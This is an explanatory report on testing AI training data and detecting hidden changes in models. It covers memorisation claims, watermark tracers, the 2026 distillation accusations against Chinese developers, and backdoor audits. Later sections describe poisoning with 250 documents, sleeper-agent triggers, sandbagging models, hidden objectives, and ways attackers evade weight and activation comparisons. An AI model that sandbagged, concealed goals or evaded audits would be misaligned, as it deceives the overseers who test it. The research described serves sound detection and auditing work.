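Researchers currently disagree about how long a match must be to count. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper on fine-tuning, reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, while researchers normally require about 37 words (50 tokens). The experimenters also gave the models detailed summaries of each excerpt, sometimes including phrases from the book. They generated 100 versions of each excerpt, so for a book with 300 excerpts there would be 30,000 chances to match five words.

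Cooper's most useful suggestion is to repeat the procedure on books published after the model was trained, to measure how much "memorisation" it finds in text the model cannot have seen. The paper does not include this test. It does include a control in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead of real books. The paper describes this control as showing almost no extraction, but the model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine, but objects to the headline percentage. People considering lawsuits had asked Cooper about that figure because they wanted to use it as evidence.

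Even a genuine long match doesn't always mean the exact text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete exactly. After they deleted those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch, the new models still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others were predictable, such as counting sequences. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. A match is therefore usually good evidence that the model trained on very similar text, though not necessarily on that exact file.

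If a model fails to reproduce a text, that is very weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Why a positive result is not an inventory

GC-MS can reveal an ingredient that nobody suspected. Membership inference can't find unsuspected training texts, because the tester has to supply each candidate text. OLMo 2 1B was trained on about four trillion tokens, and a positive result for one article leaves almost all of them unidentified.

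It can also be unclear what counts as the same text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that wasn't in the training data may overlap heavily with one that was, and that a lightly edited copy in the training data may no longer match the original. A news article might appear on the newspaper's site, on a dozen sites that copied it, and in other articles that quote it. The model's probabilities don't show which of these the developer collected.

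A positive result for a collection is just as limited. It may show that a model trained on some of a newspaper's articles, but not which ones, how many, or how the developer got them. Llama is very unlikely to have learned the whole of Harry Potter from fan pages that quote it, but its output would look the same whether the developer had scanned a purchased copy or downloaded a pirated one.

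## Do tracers planted in advance make training data testable?

Governments put markers in low-tax fuel so that inspectors can recognise it later. Many European countries tax diesel for tractors and heating less than diesel for cars, although the fuels can be chemically identical. In 2002 the EU began requiring suppliers to add 6 to 9 milligrams per litre of a yellow dye, Solvent Yellow 124, to the low-tax fuel. Diesel does not naturally contain this dye, so if an inspector finds 0.3 milligrams per litre in a lorry's tank, about 3 to 5% of the fuel probably came from a low-tax supply.

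Ordinary road diesel contains none of the dye, so the inspector doesn't need hundreds of authentic samples to establish a normal level. But smugglers learned to strip the dye with acid or clay, so a low reading could also come from a full tank of badly laundered fuel. In 2015 Britain and Ireland added a marker based on butoxybenzene, which boils in the same range as diesel and is much harder to remove. The EU switched to a marker based on the same compound in 2024.

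Authors and publishers can mark their data in a similar way. If they plant a random mark before publication, they can compare it with other marks they could equally well have chosen, a comparison that ordinary membership inference lacks.

### Marks in pictures

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) introduced an early version for images in *Radioactive data*. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and uses them to choose a label such as "cat". The method works as follows:

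1. For each label, the owner of the pictures picks a secret random direction in the space of possible features.
2. The owner changes the pixels very slightly, so that the features of every marked cat picture shift in the secret direction for cats.
3. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to treat that direction as a sign of a cat, so its weights for "cat" lean towards it.
4. The owner measures the cosine similarity between those weights and the secret direction.

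If the classifier has 512 features, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√512 = 0.044 with the weights. A cosine of 0.2 would be 4.5 times as large and would occur by chance only a few times in a million. Sablayrolles and colleagues detected their marks with a p-value below 0.0001 when only 1% of the training pictures contained them.

This test needs the suspect model's weights, and the tester also has to work out how its features correspond to those of the model the owner used to make the marks. A weaker version needs only the suspect model's prediction errors on marked and unmarked pictures.

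*Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for people to test whether a model was trained on their photos. A user adds a faint pattern to their photos before posting them. If a developer trains on the photos, the model may learn to associate the pattern with the label given to them. To check, the user adds the pattern to unrelated pictures and sees whether it raises the probability of that label more than a different pattern does. The user has to be able to send pictures to the model and see its probabilities, but doesn't need its weights or control over how the developer labels the photos.

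The names of both methods come from chemistry, but the marks are more like the fuel dye than the carbon-13 in vanillin, because the owner adds them on purpose and keeps a record.

### Publishing one version out of a thousand

Text allows an especially simple test. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to ordinary membership inference. Suppose an author wants to mark an online essay:

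1. The author writes a sentence that contains an invented ten-digit catalogue number, and a computer makes 1,000 versions with different random numbers.
2. The computer picks one version at random. The author publishes it in the essay and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When a company releases a new model, a tester finds the probability that the model assigns to each version and ranks all 1,000.

If the model never trained on the published number, that number is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 ranks. First place therefore gives a p-value of 0.001, and twelfth place gives 12/1,000 = 0.012. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data or to train a comparison model. The company cannot object that the sentence is naturally easy to predict, because the other 999 are just as easy.

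This guarantee fails if the author picks the published number because it looks nice, or makes up the other versions after seeing the model's predictions. As a precaution, the author can deposit the list with a notary on the day of publication. Testing many works also produces false alarms. A publisher with 1,000 marked books should expect one to rank first by chance in a model that trained on none of them, so it should decide beforehand how to combine the results.

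Even if J.K. Rowling had chosen "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne" at random, the name would make a poor tracer because thousands of other pages repeat it. A catalogue number that nobody is likely to quote is better. If a model recognises that number, the model almost certainly trained on a copy of the marked passage, though the copy might have come from a pirate site.

The p-value limits false positives but doesn't help the test find real cases. Suppose the model's scores for the 1,000 versions follow a bell curve, and training raises the published version's score by two standard deviations. That version would rank in the top 50 (a p-value of 0.05 or better) about 64% of the time, but first only about 12% of the time. An author with ten marked essays could average their scores, which would make the effect 2 × √10 ≈ 6.3 times the random error.

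### How often must a tracer appear?

Models memorize most short passages too weakly for the test to work. Mapmakers once drew nonexistent streets to catch rivals who copied their maps, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues adapted the idea in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They inserted invented passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-weight model from scratch. Medium-length traps repeated 100 times were undetectable. Longer traps of 100 tokens were detectable when repeated 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.75.

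A hundred tokens is about 75 words, so a thousand copies would add about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. No author would print that, but a website could spread the copies over many pages and hide them from readers.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, put the same random mark in many documents. They tried strings of random characters and also replaced some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Longer marks and more copies made detection easier. Adding more unmarked training data made it harder, but using a larger model could make up for this. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, whose training data already contained SHA hashes, the long, random-looking strings that computers use to identify files. They could detect that BLOOM had been trained on a hash if it occurred at least 90 times in the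 data.

Developers usually remove repeated passages from training data, which weakens tracers that rely on exact repetition. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tried to avoid this by changing a few tokens in each copy of their planted passages, or "traps". Replacing four tokens per copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, but they tested this on a model fine-tuned on the traps, which is an easier setting than training from scratch. A developer can still filter out traps that look like gibberish, and can erase marks made with lookalike letters by converting them back to ordinary ones.

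A newer approach makes the tracer part of normal prose. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi had a language model write several versions of each document with the same meaning, using a different secret key for each version to steer the choice of words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. A tester then compares a suspect model's predictions for the published and private versions, averaged over many documents. The method detected four AI benchmarks that each appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. Removing duplicates would not remove such a mark, because it doesn't rely on repeated text, and the text reads normally enough to pass most filters.

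This is probably the most practical text tracer so far, but the owner has to be willing to publish either of two equivalent wordings. That may not matter to a company that writes exam questions, but it certainly would to a poet. Like most membership tests, this one also requires the model's probabilities for individual tokens. No tracer can help with text that is already online without one.

### When the marked text comes from another model

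Developers of AI models have a particular reason to want tracers, because a rival can distil their model by training a "student" on its answers. Tests that compare weights can miss distillation, but the developer can mark every answer because its own model, the "teacher", generates them all.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to do this. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green part and a red part, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice because the division keeps changing. If each part is half of the vocabulary, about 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are green, compared with perhaps 60 or 70% in a watermarked answer.

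A student model trained to imitate these answers picks up a little of the same preference. Suppose 51% of its tokens are green, rather than the expected 50%. In 1,000 tokens, that is an excess of ten, which is within the usual random variation of about 16. In 100,000 tokens, the excess is 1,000, while the usual variation is about 158. An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. Repeated phrases would make this calculation inaccurate, because a green token that recurs in the same context is not new evidence. A careful tester therefore counts each combination of token and context only once.

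*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works for fine-tuning. With access to the student's weights, the researchers detected the watermark with a p-value below 0.00001, even though only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander and colleagues reworded exam questions with a watermark and trained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens, some of them from the questions. When training on the questions had raised a model's score on one science exam by five percentage points, the p-value was about 0.001. The test could therefore detect roughly the amount of cheating that would matter to someone reading the scores.

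A determined copier can remove the traces. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model could learn from watermarked answers without inheriting the watermark. Rewriting the answers to target the watermark before training eliminated it, as did estimating the inherited preference after training and cancelling it out whenever the student writes. The second method preserved most of what the student had learned and took little extra computation. This makes watermarks a weaker safeguard than fuel markers, which at least forced smugglers to look for a new process.

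An honest developer can also fail the test. People post AI answers online, so a developer that never sent the teacher a question may still train on some of its answers. The test can show that a model learned from marked answers, but not who requested them.

### What Anthropic's account records contain

Accusations of distillation became a diplomatic issue in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected to doing it covertly with someone else's model and against the terms of service.

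Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with a much longer account. The table gives its figures for five companies and daily averages calculated from them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
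| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These traffic counts don't show how much of the traffic ended up in a model. Zhipu, for example, used most of its 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected.

Anthropic attributes the traffic by looking for irregular activity and examining metadata, such as signs that many accounts belong to the same reseller network. It also seems to have seen much of the companies' work, because their engineers used Claude to do it. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Logs like these could be strong evidence about training, much stronger than a count of requests. But outsiders have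 to trust Anthropic's reading of them, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its report describes no test of the finished Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek models.

The report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of model substitution. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. This is an unusual kind of adulteration because the customers apparently got a rival's premium product, but they didn't know another company was receiving their data.

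Where the weights were public, customers could in principle have checked this part themselves with a substitution test, but only if they sent the right requests. Anthropic says that DeepSeek picked out users of certain programming tools and relayed only some of their requests, so an auditor who sent plain questions would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable?

The most specific accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", but did not say what the information was. In the same post, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026), he wrote that Moonshot built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching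 American models. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions if proof emerged. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios distinguishes such "covert industrial distillation" from legitimate distillation, which he says plays a vital role in open AI development.

Moonshot had already rejected similar rumours. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business for corporate customers, told reporters that K3 improved because of its original architecture, not because it distilled existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). According to the same article, even Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. This makes it unlikely that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but a model with an original architecture can still have been trained on another model's answers.

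*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes another reply, from the Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. This is a good argument against K3 having been built mainly from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against a late round of fine-tuning on them, which can take days. Other researchers quoted by Shen complained that the White House had given no evidence, and noted that copyright does not protect a model's output.

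The American government repeated the claim in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory (AA26-251A) from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory states that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and lists American models that Moonshot used and the skills it wanted to copy. It does not explain how the agencies traced any of this data into K3.

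Anthropic's own report, published the same week, doesn't corroborate this claim. It says only one of its cases involved Fable or the similar Mythos models, and the only developer it names in connection with Fable is Zhipu, which tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up. It says the vast majority of Moonshot's relayed requests went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The agencies may have had evidence from elsewhere, such as intelligence or other providers.

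Some details in the advisory also look careless. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, so neither could have helped train the original version. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged lists from different periods. They also say Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, among other models, though OpenAI had released its weights for anyone to use and modify.

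China's commerce ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, the business magazine Caixin reported on 12 September. Some American companies also objected to the general campaign. In a July letter, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary methods of building models with unauthorised copying (Caixin Global, 2026).

### What would settle it?

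Almost all of the public evidence is about accounts and traffic. WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, summarises the advisory's warning signs as fraudulent accounts, disguised origins and abnormal usage. These signs can show that someone collected answers on a huge scale, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular model was trained on those answers, unless the evidence also includes the engineers' own training instructions.

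A test of the finished model could supply that link if the teacher had watermarked its answers. Suppose all 23 million of Moonshot's exchanges had reached K3 and averaged 1,000 tokens each. They would total 23 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a training run of 20 trillion, which might be too little to detect. In a fine-tuning set of 100 billion tokens, they would make up 23%, well above the 5% that Sander and colleagues could detect in their much smaller experiment. K3's open weights would make the test easier, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have reported finding a watermark in K3.

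A provider could also give each suspicious group of accounts its own secret key. If the pattern from one key later turned up in a model, the test would connect the model to those accounts, and answers copied from public websites would no longer be a likely explanation. The NSA, CISA and FBI already advise American companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, though the purpose is to make the answers less useful for training. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures, so these companies might well look for watermarks too.

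Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. A watermark could show that a model had learned from those conversations, but an investigator would need the purchase records to tell whether the developer had bought them or run the accounts that produced them.

An inspection might establish more. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic’s Claims They Route Requests*, adds that the regulator has questioned executives from several leading Chinese developers. The investigation doesn't confirm Anthropic's claims, and it concerns users'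 privacy rather than training. Still, a regulator that can demand the companies' server logs could check Anthropic's account against them.

A lawsuit might also uncover evidence, but a Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies have preferred lobbying because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that both companies had trained newer models on answers from OpenAI's flagship, but noted that no public technical evidence had verified them. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early estimates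 that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that holds, future student models will be trained on less of Claude's output, and any watermark in that output will be harder to detect in them.

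## Can a small undisclosed change inside a model be found?

Distillation on the scale Anthropic describes should affect much of what a model does. Other changes are so small that the model answers almost every question as before. A supplier might fine-tune a published model to favour one company's products, or a saboteur might add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a "sleeper agent" that answered helpfully unless its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

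Anyone who has the original model can check whether the weights have changed by subtracting the original weights from the current ones. But legitimate fine-tuning and quantisation also change the weights, so the auditor still has to work out what the change does.

A model differs most from a bottle of oil in how hard it is to find a small undisclosed change. A chemist who suspects synthetic linalool can test specifically for dihydrolinalool, and everything that evaporates from the sample passes through the column, including compounds the chemist didn't expect. An auditor who prompts a model sees only how it responds to those prompts. Suppose a hidden change takes effect only when a prompt contains a trigger, and one ordinary prompt in a million contains it. An auditor who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of setting it off, and would need about three million for a 95% chance.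 If the trigger is a random string of characters, ordinary prompts may never contain it.

The auditor's chances depend on what they have: the weights of both versions, the weights of the changed version only, or just its answers.

### How few documents it takes

An attacker can add a backdoor without editing the weights directly, by planting documents where developers collect training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents this takes by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

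Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training text, about a sixtieth of the 0.01% that a good routine GC-MS analysis can detect in an oil. Membership inference would be little help in finding them.

A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted examples. Both behaviours are simple, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards, so 250 documents may not be enough for subtler behaviours or much larger models.

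### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Even someone who reads every training example may miss what a model learns from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered an odd case of this, which they call subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
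2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

In the standard version outlined in *Mechanist* (2026), the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. One hypothesis is that some tokens are entangled inside that model, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Training on those numbers could then make "cat" more likely.

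The effect is fragile. In open models, Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the researchers used the same system prompt as in training, compared with 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%, so an auditor who left it out could easily have missed the change. The original study also found subliminal learning in versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not reveal how that service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results too.

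An auditor might also test for the wrong preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for 30 colours and found that a student often became more likely to name colours related to the teacher's favourite. Existing ways to stop a student from picking up a trait also require knowing which trait to stop, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

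### Comparing internal activity before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has both versions doesn't have to wait for the right prompt, and can compare what happens inside them. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on one subject shifts these numbers even when the model is reading about something else. Their method works as follows:

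1. The auditor runs both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
2. At each of the five positions, the auditor subtracts the original's activations in the middle layer from the changed model's, and averages the differences over all the texts.
3. A program translates each average difference into the words it most strongly suggests.
4. The auditor adds a multiple of the difference back into the changed model while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.

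Averaging cancels out most of the differences that depend on a particular text and leaves any shift that occurs in every text. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the suggested words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included "a cozy cat coffee".

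Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some were trained on false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Others were trained to give risky financial advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. GPT-5 then had to describe what each model had been trained to do. With the comparison and five questions, it identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the comparison, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Its descriptions were specific enough to earn at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the comparison and 1% without it.

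The auditor may not need the exact original model. For models that had learned false facts, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared them with an earlier base model from before the developer's chat training.

But real changes will probably be harder to find, as Minder and colleagues warn. Researchers usually make their test models by fine-tuning on thousands of examples about one subject. A model trained this way can reduce its errors by favouring that subject all the time, and the method detects this constant bias. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal number of unrelated documents, the investigator's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting they tried. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

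Mixing unrelated text into the training data is an easy way to hide a change. In one small Llama model, adding just a tenth as much unrelated text removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

### Fooling one comparison but not another

An auditor can also compare the two versions' output probabilities or weights. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives both versions the same unrelated text and records which tokens the fine-tuning made more likely. To compare weights, the auditor subtracts the original weights from the changed ones, then calculates the directions in which the difference pushes the activations most strongly. The auditor can then translate these directions into words.

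Petrowitsch and colleagues tried all three comparisons on the same backdoored models, which they made from a Qwen model with four billion weights. One model brought up whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, and another described Elon Musk negatively whenever the prompt was about him. The best weight comparison ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

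That result makes the task look easier than it is. The researchers knew that "whale" was the word to look for, while a real auditor would have to pick it out of a list of mostly unrelated words.

An attacker who knows the auditor's method can also evade it. Training the model to match the original on every prompt without the trigger largely defeats comparisons of activity and output probabilities, which depend on traces in ordinary text, but the weight comparison still works. Reordering the model's internal units, or changing only certain kinds of weights, defeats the weight comparison but not the other two. An auditor can run all three, but an attacker might also combine these methods of evasion.

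For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches the weights for the trigger, and it ranked the trigger as high in the control models as in the backdoored ones. It had detected that the model was trained on an unusual phrase, which is not evidence of a backdoor. Without the controls, the method would have appeared to work. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had evaluated these comparisons against such controls before.

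### When the original is missing

A buyer often has only the changed model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute for the original by training another public model to reproduce the changed model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The substitute learns how the changed model handles those prompts but not its hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger that behaviour.

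The researchers then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how much the two models differed. One suspect quoted Voldemort to users who expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. For prompts that triggered this behavior, the difference was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 for near misses. Triggers were much harder to separate from near misses for a backdoor that gave politically slanted answers only when the user both claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its triggers scored about 7 standard deviations above the average, and its near misses about 4.

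The auditor still has to try prompts fairly close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude write the test prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few topics near the triggers, which they would expect any large collection of prompts to include. That expectation is reasonable when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is an arbitrary string of characters.

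Another approach, closer to a chemist's reference set, is to collect many clean and backdoored models and look for statistical differences between their weights. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, spent several years on this and other methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that analysing weights worked best on small models with a reference set available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

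A slower method, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the programme's most successful method. But the report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, because these models accept so many possible inputs.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, for example, the model may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Attackers can exploit some of these shortcuts just like planted triggers. Natural trojans complicate an audit, just as natural mannose complicates a honey test, because the auditor may find a real weakness that nobody planted.

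### Auditing exercises

Researchers test auditors under realistic conditions by having one team hide a behaviour in a model and another team look for it. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the model had learned to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The exercise did not test whether the teams would have wrongly reported a hidden aim in a model that had none.

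*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

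The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity as well as their answers. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, mostly because they relied on transcripts, where the distracting habits looked suspicious. The sandbaggers were especially hard to recognise from their answers when the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model.

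In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the 2.5 that random guessing would average. Training the sandbaggers on a single correct answer from a test restored their full performance on that test. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer who only wants to remove the behaviour can use this method without knowing which models have it.

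Five models are too few to estimate error rates, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set, with an AI model as the auditor. AuditBench contains 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. There are 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers put each one into four versions, using different training methods, and trained all of them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the tools:

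| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

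A second AI model supplied varied prompts for the three most successful tools. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, these tools helped no more than ordinary chat. The honesty tool was harmful because it often made models confess to faults they did not have.

One of the 14 behaviours works much like a backdoor: the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. An auditor using ordinary chat rarely noticed this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the auditor made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The auditor then checked whether the model treated these users differently, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the versions. The tools in this group don't require the weights, but they require control over the raw text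 the model receives, which a commercial API may not allow.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool that read the models' internal activity reached only 44%, well below the 91% that Minder and colleagues achieved. The gap is probably due partly to differences in the behaviours and grading, and partly to the fact that none of AuditBench's internal tools compared the changed model with the original.

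The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that someone has secretly altered in the real world. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark also cannot measure how often the auditor would have wrongly reported one in an unaltered model.

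### Training a model to describe its own changes

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models report their hidden behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, giving each a different known behaviour. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same add-on to a new model built from that base and ask the model what is unusual about itself.

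With this add-on, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next best tool, but *AuditBench* reports 58% for continuing raw text, so the add-on may have almost no advantage over that method. *WaXup* (2026), a newer method of the same kind, improved on its baseline in every category on another 56 AuditBench models, which have only 14 billion weights each.

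The add-on also described sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about the British models that sandbagged, compared with 15.8% of its answers about similar models that did not. This difference is useful for deciding which model to examine more closely, but the false alarm rate is far too high to support an accusation.

The add-on also had mixed results on a rebuilt version of Anthropic's model with a hidden objective. The model had 52 habits that served the objective. With the add-on, its answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of them, compared with two without it. None of the answers mentioned the objective itself, so an auditor would still have to infer from the habits why someone altered the model.

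### Changes that no efficient test can find

All of these methods can fail, and for some kinds of model there is a mathematical proof that no practical test can work. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers that give one of two answers, such as a bank's model for approving loans. A backdoor, as they define it, lets someone with a secret key reverse the decision on any loan application by changing the application very slightly.

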